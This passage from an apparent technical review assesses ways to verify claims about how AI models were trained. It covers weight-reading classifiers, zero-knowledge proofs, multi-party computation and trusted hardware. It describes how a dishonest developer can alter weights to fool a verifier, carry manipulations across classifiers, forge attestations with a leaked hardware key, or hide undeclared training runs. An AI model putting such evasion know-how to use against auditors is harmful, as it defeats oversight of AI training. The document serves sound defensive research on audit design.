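The table shows how well this worked and how it affected honest provers. The last two columns give the share of true claims accepted, averaged over all the targets, with the threshold set to accept 5% of false claims from provers who had not manipulated their models. Duddu and colleagues don't state the threshold they used for manipulated models, so the rates for those models are not directly comparable with the rates in the last two columns.

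| Task and property | Targets where the hardened classifier accepted 5% or more of manipulated models | Highest such rate | True claims accepted before hardening | True claims accepted after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, links per paper | 0 of 9 | 0% | 82% | 75% |
| X-rays, share of women | 1 of 7 | 25% (target 60%) | 81% | 77% |
| Census, share of women | 7 of 11 | 35% (target 70%) | 47% | 45% |
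| Census, share of white people | 9 of 11 | 35% (target 10%) | 42% | 41% |

On the citation data, hardening stopped every manipulated model but also led the verifier to reject more honest provers. On the census data, it led to few additional rejections of honest provers on average, but left most targets open to manipulation. For the 90% women target, the acceptance rate for manipulated models rose from 3% to 22%.

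Results for some targets changed much more than the averages. For a target of 12 links per paper, the share of true claims accepted fell from 61% to 37%. The verifier may still be better overall for this target, since it went from accepting every manipulated model to accepting none. For a target of 10% white people, however, it accepted only 6% of true claims, down from 21% and barely better than chance, and still accepted 35% of manipulated models.

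Duddu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and it mostly was by their main measure, AUC, which typically changed by a few hundredths (for example, from 0.86 to 0.84). But AUC averages over all thresholds, and a verifier has to choose one. The fall from 61% to 37% shows how much an honest prover can lose at a strict threshold.

These results may also make the hardened classifier look more robust than it is. Duddu and colleagues don't say whether they developed new manipulations against it. A prover who knew about the hardening could train a hardened substitute and look for changes that fool the substitute. Defences for image classifiers have often looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them, so the zero rates on the citation data show only that hardening stops the manipulations tested.

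### Whether a manipulation carries over to another classifier

A prover who doesn't have the verifier's classifier needs a manipulation that works on classifiers the prover has never seen. Stock and colleagues tested this while trying to protect privacy. They altered the weights of trained models until a classifier could no longer tell which of two properties the training data had. A dishonest prover could use the same method to make the classifier give the answer the verifier wants, rather than to leave it undecided.

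The method was very effective against a single known classifier. Before the changes, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate at detecting whether handwritten digits contained added noise, whether a third or half of the people in census data were women, and whether a set of face photographs showed only white people or none. Afterwards, they could no longer distinguish these cases. Altering a model took between 3 and 30 seconds and reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

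A second classifier, trained in the same way on different shadow models, could still detect the property in most of the altered digit models. Stock and colleagues therefore altered 200 of these models against 15 classifiers in turn and tested them with 5 others. Some of the 5 still classified most or all of the models correctly and with high confidence, while others were confidently wrong because the changes had altered the models too much.

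This seems to be because the trace of the data is spread over many weights, and different classifiers rely on different parts of it. Stock and colleagues estimated which of a model's roughly 100,000 weights mattered most to two classifiers trained on the same shadow models. Many weights that mattered a lot to one classifier mattered little to the other.

Duddu and colleagues' manipulations carried over much better than Stock and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Stock and colleagues stopped as soon as the classifier's output favored neither answer, while a prover who wants to be accepted can keep going until the substitute gives the wrong answer with high confidence. The extra margin leaves room for differences between classifiers. Duddu and colleagues also gave the substitute the same architecture as the verifier's classifier and used the same single layer as input to both.

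A verifier could use these differences by training several classifiers, keeping them secret and accepting a model only if all of them accept it. But each classifier also rejects some honest provers. If five classifiers each rejected 5% of true claims independently, together they would reject 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Their mistakes would probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower. The prover can also train several substitutes, and this sometimes works, as Stock and colleagues showed by pushing some classifiers to the wrong answer.

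### Changing the training instead of the weights

A prover can also interfere earlier, by changing the data or the training procedure so that the finished model no longer resembles the verifier's shadow models. Stock and colleagues added random noise to photographs of faces before training. The accuracy of a classifier that had to identify which of two racial makeups the training data had then fell from 86.5% to 52%, close to chance. The noise also lowered the models' own accuracy by 13 percentage points. A different kind of noise worked almost as well against the classifier and lowered the models' accuracy by 4.4 points. On census data, training on artificial records modelled on the real ones reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.5% to 61.5%.

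These changes hide the makeup of the data but don't push the classifier towards a particular answer, so they are less useful to a prover who needs to pass. Stock and colleagues didn't retrain the classifier on models changed in the same way, which they expect would restore some of its accuracy. A verifier can only retrain it this way if it knows which changes the prover made.

An honest prover who hardens a model for safety reasons could unintentionally make its training data harder to verify. Suri and colleagues found that, among models hardened against altered photographs, the more robust a model was, the harder it was to infer the share of women in its training data. *Differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can influence a model, seems to be less of a problem. Stock and colleagues report that it only slightly reduces the success of property inference. Duddu and colleagues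 expect it to help a verifier who knows the settings, because an earlier study found the inference more successful in that case.

### How well the evidence supports "neither effective nor robust"

Duddu's slides describe ML-based mechanisms as "neither effective nor robust" and add that ensuring robustness "further degrades effectiveness". The slides cite two papers for the first claim, both of which test only proof of learning, and cite nothing for the second.

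Duddu's co-author Asokan uses the milder phrase "error-prone and not robust" in his slides. He cites the same two papers, along with their joint paper on attesting training data, and doesn't mention a trade-off. An earlier poster from the group, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), described previous methods as often too narrow, "inefficient or inaccurate", and its summary doesn't mention manipulation.

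Unlike the slides, the joint paper by Duddu and colleagues concludes that the hardened classifier is robust and efficient but not effective enough to use alone. But the paper's results on robustness fit the slides better. It treats a false acceptance rate of 5% or more as a failure, and the hardened classifier reached that rate for 17 of the 38 targets, 16 of them in the census data.

However, the slides' conclusion is too broad. For 10 of the 38 targets, the hardened classifier accepted at least 95% of true claims at the strict threshold and fewer than 5% of manipulated models. These include the census targets of 0% and 100%, three of the X-ray targets and three of the citation targets. The method might be good enough for a regulator who only wanted to know whether a dataset left out women entirely, although a better manipulation could still fool it. It would not be good enough to confirm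 that half the people were women.

*Dataset inference*, another ML-based check, has similar weaknesses. It tests whether a suspect model learned from a particular owner's data. According to *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), the test wrongly flags some models that were trained independently on similar data. This still happened when the separate model that makes the test's decision had more training data. A thief can also escape detection by training the stolen model on deliberately altered examples, though this makes the model less accurate. The paper concerns ownership and gives no error rates for claims about the makeup of a dataset.

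### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The slides' claim about a trade-off could refer to several different changes a verifier might make.

One way to harden the verifier is to raise the score a model needs to pass. Like any stricter check, this reduces false acceptances but rejects more honest provers, and it is a poor defence against manipulation. Manipulation raises a bad model's score and leaves honest models' scores unchanged, so a strict threshold may reject most of the honest models before it rejects the manipulated ones. Duddu and colleagues report only one acceptance rate for manipulated models per target, so their results don't show how much a stricter threshold would help.

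Adversarial training fits the claim best. After hardening, the share of true claims accepted fell for 21 of the 38 targets, rose for 9 and stayed the same for 8. The average fell from 60% to 57%. If hardening made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would occur about 4% of the time. The targets also overlap (a dataset with 40% women counts towards the 30%, 40% and 50% targets), which weakens the evidence further. Hardening probably does make the classifier less accurate, but the average loss is small compared with the errors it was already making.

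Suri and colleagues note that image classifiers usually become less accurate when developers harden them, which is some reason to expect the same of a verifier. Suppose a hardened verifier must give the same answer when each weight of the model it checks changes by up to 0.03. If an honest model and a dishonest one differ by no more than 0.06 in every weight, the set of weights halfway between them is within 0.03 of both. The verifier has to give all three the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of the two models.

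But two models trained from different random starting weights will probably differ by more than 0.06 in at least one weight, and one such weight is enough to avoid the conflict. So this argument doesn't show that a hardened classifier must be less accurate. The drops in accuracy that Duddu and colleagues measured may instead come from having too few shadow models, or from a classifier that was too simple to learn both tasks. If so, a verifier could reduce the drop by training more shadow models, though they didn't test this.

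A verifier could also demand an exact match, which for a claim about data means accepting only the stated share and not the neighbouring ones. Exact targets gave a lower AUC than the wider targets in 23 of the 38 cases, a higher one in 11 and the same in 4. This is a trade-off between accuracy and the precision of the claim, not between accuracy and robustness. Duddu and colleagues chose the width of each target before testing manipulated models, and their results don't show whether an exact claim is harder to fake than a loose one.

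In proof of learning, by contrast, requiring an exact match between checkpoints makes forgery harder. The slides' claim holds when a verifier tightens the tolerance on ordinary training logs, but exactly reproducible training largely avoids the problem, though it takes extra computing time. Attestation classifiers have no equivalent, because the verifier has no correct set of weights to compare with the prover's.

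*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports that some classifiers that read weights resist gradient-based attacks even without adversarial training. In those experiments, though, each network encoded an image or a three-dimensional object, and the classifier had to recognise what was encoded. Reading weights doesn't protect a verifier by itself, since Duddu and colleagues' unhardened classifiers accepted every manipulated citation model.

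## What cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware guarantee, and at what cost

Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware both end in an exact check that a claim either passes or fails. The verifier doesn't have to decide how much numerical error to allow, as when re-running a log, or which score is high enough, as when reading a model's weights. Cryptographic proofs require an enormous amount of extra computation. Trusted hardware adds little computation, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip.

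### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

The prover first publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the training settings. It then must express all of training as equations between whole numbers. For example, if a training step moves a weight from 0.80 to 0.75, multiplying every number by 100 turns the step into 80 − 5 = 75. If the prover claims that the new weight is 76, the equation is false. Whole-number arithmetic also gives the same result on every machine, so the check needs no tolerance for rounding differences.

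Some functions in a neural network, such as exponentials, are hard to write as equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, a *lookup*. The prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

The prover runs the training and commits to every intermediate value. If the verifier checked the equations relating these values one by one, it would see the private data and do at least as much work as the prover. The prover therefore combines the equations into *polynomials*, expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 2. If the prover cheats in even one equation, the resulting polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d values of x. The verifier checks the polynomial at a random value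 of x. If the degree is 100 and x has 2⁶¹ possible values, a false claim passes this check with probability at most 100/2⁶¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, where each result is a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a small polynomial, which halves the remaining problem. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *zkLoRA* that the two parties can avoid this exchange by deriving the random numbers from a hash. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

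Unless the prover can break the underlying cryptography, a single false number anywhere in the proved computation will almost certainly make the proof fail. Re-running a random sample of a log, by contrast, will probably miss a single false stretch.

The proof covers only the whole-number version of the training. A developer who trained a model with ordinary floating-point numbers can't use it to prove how that exact model was trained, because the whole-number calculation would produce slightly different weights.

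### How large a network a prover can handle

*LAMINATOR*, by Duddu and colleagues, gives the example of logistic regression, for which training and proving took 72 seconds per epoch on 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) records with 1,024 attributes each.

Proving the training of neural networks takes far longer. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented a system called Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* and tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. The preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per training step with batches of only 16 images, while Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put it at about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, one epoch on 50,000 images would take about 33 days.

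Each new Kaizen proof also covers all the earlier training steps, so the verifier needs only the last one. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training was.

Proving the training of larger models has become feasible because developers often fine-tune them with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Liao and colleagues' system proves all three parts of a LoRA training step for language models of up to 13 billion weights: computing the model's outputs, computing the gradients and updating the added weights. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

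*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs of individual LoRA steps into one certificate for a whole run. Proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. A laptop can check the final certificate in 181 milliseconds.

| System | What the prover proves | Size of model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training of all weights | 10 million weights | 15–22 minutes per step |
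| zkLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning steps | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A whole LoRA run | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's test results | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds per audit, main operations only |

The largest network for which a training step has been proven has 13 billion weights if LoRA steps count, but apparently only about 200 million if the step must update every weight. Nobody seems to have published a proof of a complete training run, from random weights to the finished model, for a language model of the size that companies now sell.

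Xia and colleagues explain why proofs take so much computation. AI chips are built to multiply short numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many smaller operations. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights. Proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Committing to these values and moving them in and out of memory adds more time.

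A thousandfold overhead rules out proving every step of a large training run. A run that occupies a cluster of computers for three months would take about 250 years to prove on the same cluster. Liu and Sharma call exact certification "conceptually simple, but practically intractable at scale when done naively".

This factor may fall. In 2024, proving that a 13-billion-weight model had correctly processed a text took about 0.39 seconds per token. Xia and colleagues also list a 2026 system that takes 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights, though that figure comes from the vendor's blog and the two tests differ in several ways. Both figures are for running a finished model, whereas training also involves computing gradients and updating the weights for every batch.

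### Proving the result instead of the training

To reduce computation, some researchers prove a property of the finished model instead of proving every training step. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is close to the mathematically best one for its data. This method suits simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, but not deep networks.

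Liang and colleagues' method lets a developer prove a language model's loss on test texts chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The proof time doesn't depend on how long the model trained. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

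An auditor can use the proof to check a claim about a model's abilities, or to see whether the model's loss on a particular document is suspiciously low. The proof can't establish that women made up half of the training data, because it doesn't cover how training produced the weights.

### Training on data that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets the verifier have the training repeated without anyone seeing the data. Duddu and colleagues use two servers run by separate companies. The prover splits every number x into two shares, x₁ and x₂, so that

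x = x₁ + x₂ mod Q

where "mod Q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by Q. Suppose Q is 100 and the number is 37. The prover picks 82 at random as one share and makes the other 55, since 82 + 55 = 137, which leaves 37. Each server sees one share, which looks random and reveals nothing about the number.

To add two secret numbers, each server just adds its own shares. To multiply them, the servers have to exchange messages, and training a neural network involves a vast number of multiplications.

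The servers count how many records have the required property and compare the count with the claim. They then train a model on the same shares, so the prover can't switch datasets. The verifier adds the two servers' output shares to get the verdict and the trained weights.

Duddu and colleagues put the method's false acceptance and false rejection rates at zero, because the servers count the actual records instead of estimating from the model's weights. Those rates depend on both servers following the protocol and not sharing what they know. A server secretly working for the prover could change the verdict by altering its share of the answer. Protocols that withstand such cheating exist, but they require more computation and communication.

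Even in the less demanding version, a single attestation for the X-ray and census tasks took 18 to 35 minutes and required the servers to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, although the networks they trained had only three layers. Counting the records accounted for 0.01 gigabytes of this, so almost all the data transfer comes from proving that the model was trained on those records. The servers also have to train the model again for every new attestation, whereas any number of verifiers can check the same zero-knowledge proof.

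### Using a classifier first and cryptography for the rest

Duddu and colleagues reduce the number of cryptographic checks by first applying the classifier that reads a model's weights. The verifier can set the classifier to accept only 5% of false claims and let rejected provers ask for a cryptographic check. Alternatively, the verifier can set it to reject only 5% of true claims and spot-check accepted provers cryptographically.

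The fallback works well against provers who don't manipulate their models. In the earlier example of 100 provers who claim their census data is 50% women, the classifier accepts 6.5 of the 50 true claims and 2.5 of the 50 false ones. The other 43 or so truthful provers then ask for a cryptographic check and pass, while the dishonest ones have no reason to ask. The verifier then accepts 50 true claims and 2.5 false ones, which lowers the false share of accepted claims from 28% to about 5%. The 43 checks would take 13 to 25 hours if the servers did them one after another, less than half the time needed to check all 100 provers.

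But a prover who fools the classifier never faces the cryptographic check. The hardened classifier accepted 22% of manipulated models for this target. If all 50 dishonest provers manipulated their models, it would accept 11 of them at that rate, and about 18% of the accepted claims would be false even after every wrongly rejected honest prover had appealed. The fallback therefore makes the method more effective but no more robust.

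Spot checks can catch manipulated models, but the verifier needs to run many checks when the classifier is weak. With the lenient setting, the classifier accepts 47.5 true claims and 38.5 false ones. Spot-checking half of these 86 claims removes about 19 false ones and leaves about 19, which make up 29% of the remaining claims. Checking all 86 would remove every false claim but take nearly as much computation as skipping the classifier. Spot checks make more sense if a failed check carries a large fine, since the fine can deter provers whom the verifier doesn't check.

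### How trusted hardware signs a statement about training

*LAMINATOR*, by Duddu and colleagues, uses Intel SGX *enclaves*, trusted execution environments that keep out even the operating system, which the prover controls.

When the prover loads the training program into an enclave, the processor computes a hash of the program. The program hashes the training data as it reads them, trains the model and hashes the final model. It then has the hardware sign a statement containing the hashes of the program, data, settings, architecture and final model. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from genuine hardware, and compares the program's hash with that of a program known to train correctly.

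The verifier compares hashes instead of weights, so it doesn't have to re-run any training or allow for small numerical differences. The program can also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If the prover swaps the dataset or edits the program, the hashes in the signed statement change.

Attested statements can be combined to support a larger claim. One enclave can attest that women make up half of the records in a dataset with a certain hash, and another can attest that a model was trained on a dataset with the same hash. Together, these statements show that women make up half of the records in the model's training data. Chantasantitam and colleagues add a statement that links the original dataset to its cleaned version.

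### What hardware attestation adds to the training time

In *LAMINATOR*, measuring and signing added at most 0.32% to training time. However, Duddu and colleagues measured this increase against training that already ran inside an enclave, on an ordinary processor without a GPU. That baseline is very slow, and training a text classifier with only 2 million weights took 59 hours.

Chantasantitam and colleagues' *PAL\*M* removes this bottleneck by combining Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which has its own protected mode. The GPU supplies a signed statement about its configuration, and the final attestation covers both the Intel processor and the GPU.

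Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the program fetches records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the prover could replace a record after the program has hashed it. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record when the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The same records give the same result in any order because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the prover can't swap two records unnoticed.

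The table shows how much longer each task took with *PAL\*M* than on the same protected machine without it.

| Task | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how an attribute is distributed in a large text collection | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion weights | 0.1–0.2% | 1–2% |
| Testing those models on exam questions | 1–3% | 8–13% |

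These figures are calculated from the published times. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead divide the extra time by the total time, which gives 42.5% for the first task and makes the slowdown look smaller.

The overhead varies so much because hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task. That adds little to training GPT-2, which takes 43 milliseconds per record, but a lot to measuring an attribute, which takes less than 4. However, the prover has to hash each dataset only once.

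A slowdown of a few percent is tiny compared with a proof that takes a thousand times as long as the training. But *PAL\*M* used a single GPU, and developers train large models on thousands of them. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest to its own part of the data, and that the verifier could combine the hashes. They leave open what happens if some machines are corrupted.

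The hardware also measures a program only when it starts. Chantasantitam's 2026 University of Waterloo thesis, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, points out that this misses later attacks, such as loading a malicious checkpoint or corrupting the weights in memory. The thesis presents EVOLVE, a system that watches the program's memory accesses as it runs and checks that only the right part of the program changes the output. The test application was a program that directs inputs to different classifiers, so the test doesn't show how well the approach works for training.

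### What happens if the signing key leaks

Someone who extracts the hardware's signing key can sign a statement about a training run that never happened, and the verifier will accept it. They can forge any claim the hardware could attest to, using almost no computation.

In 2025, several research teams published attacks that used physical access to a machine to extract secrets, including signing keys in some cases, from the trusted hardware of major processor makers. The vendors mostly replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks and that customers should keep the machines in secure places.

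That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company and wants to keep other people out. It is much less reassuring for verifying training, because the prover, whom the verifier doesn't trust, often owns the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their design's scope, including attacks on the memory connection and swapping one GPU for another. They used an automated proof tool to check that their protocol resists forged and replayed statements, but that analysis assumes the hardware keeps its keys secret.

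Duddu and colleagues acknowledge in *LAMINATOR* that a leaked key would undermine attestation, and they leave preventing leaks to the manufacturers. A manufacturer can revoke a key once it learns of a leak, but a forged statement looks exactly like a genuine one, so the leak may go unnoticed. A verifier could insist on training in a data centre whose owner is independent of the prover, but it would then have to trust that owner as well as the manufacturer.

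Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem because the prover has no secret that would let it prove a false claim. A regulator who can't control access to the prover's machines has a good reason to prefer a proof where one is practical.

### What neither method can prove

A valid proof, or a signature from sound hardware, shows that a particular computation ran on particular inputs and gave a particular output. This would prevent the log forgery described earlier, because invented checkpoints would not satisfy the proof's equations and a genuine enclave would not sign them. It would also stop a prover from fooling a classifier by altering the weights, because the altered model would not match the attested one.

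Neither cryptographic proofs nor trusted hardware can show that the data are what the prover says they are. Suppose a firm's dataset is 30% women, and the firm relabels enough men as women to raise the recorded share to 50%. An enclave will count the labels correctly and sign the result, and a cryptographic proof will confirm the same count. The records could also be invented, stolen or altered to plant a backdoor.

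*LAMINATOR* therefore adds a separate root of trust for facts that no computation can establish. An outside organisation examines a dataset and signs a certificate about a property such as its origin. The certificate identifies the dataset by its hash, so the verifier can combine it with the hardware's attestations. The certificate's value depends entirely on how carefully the organisation examined the dataset.

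The verifier also has to know that the program does what its name suggests. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy. Attestation can confirm that a developer used a certain program for private training, but it doesn't detect bugs in that program.

Neither method rules out other training runs. A firm can train twenty models and attest only the one that looks best. It can also prove that it trained one model properly and then offer its customers another. The verifier can detect this substitution only by comparing the model in use with the hash or commitment in the attestation.

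A proof covers only the computation a firm submits, which matters most for rules that limit training. Such rules require evidence that the firm stayed under the limit, but a proof shows only that it did at least a certain amount of computation. If a firm has 10,000 chips and proves what 6,000 of them did, the proof gives no information about the other 4,000.

### What proposals for verifying rules on large training runs combine

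Rules for the most capable AI models increasingly apply above a threshold of total training computation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators must rely on developers' reports, and that an international agreement would face the same problem with more at stake. Their proposal for large training runs has several parts because a proof alone would leave the gaps described above.

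The developer first commits to a specification of the training, which can stay private. During the run, the computers publish commitments to their intermediate results, so the developer can't make up those results afterwards. Network traffic observed between the computers provides evidence from outside the developer's records. Zero-knowledge proofs then show that the committed results are consistent with the specification.

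These proofs come in three kinds: one for the start of training, one for steps during the run, and one to show that the whole run follows a policy. Unlike the whole-number proofs, they would check the floating-point calculation the GPUs actually performed, so the developer would not have to train a separate version of the model for the proof.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to develop and slow training by less than 10%. They expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. These are forecasts for a system that nobody has built, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems. The 10% figure covers the slowdown in training, not the computation needed for proofs. If a proof takes a thousand times as much computation as the step it covers, proving one step in a thousand would double the total computation. A single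 false step would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected for proof, unless another part of the system flagged it.

Other designs rely on trusted hardware instead of the proofs that Peigné and colleagues use. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines hardware attestation with signed records of each stage in a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. An independent service keeps these records in a *transparency log*, where later changes would be visible. A verifier can check the records for stages that are missing or were carried out by someone unauthorised. The researchers work at Intel, which makes some of the hardware. They tested the design by fine-tuning two existing language models. They assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they do not address physical attacks.

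Both proposals make developers commit to what they do as they do it, and both use evidence from outside the computation. *Atlas* can expose a missing stage in the history of a model that a developer presents to the verifier, but not a model that the developer never mentions. To detect such a model, a regulator needs an independent way to account for the computers, such as the network observations that Peigné and colleagues propose. Those observations would have to cover every cluster large enough to matter, including undeclared ones.
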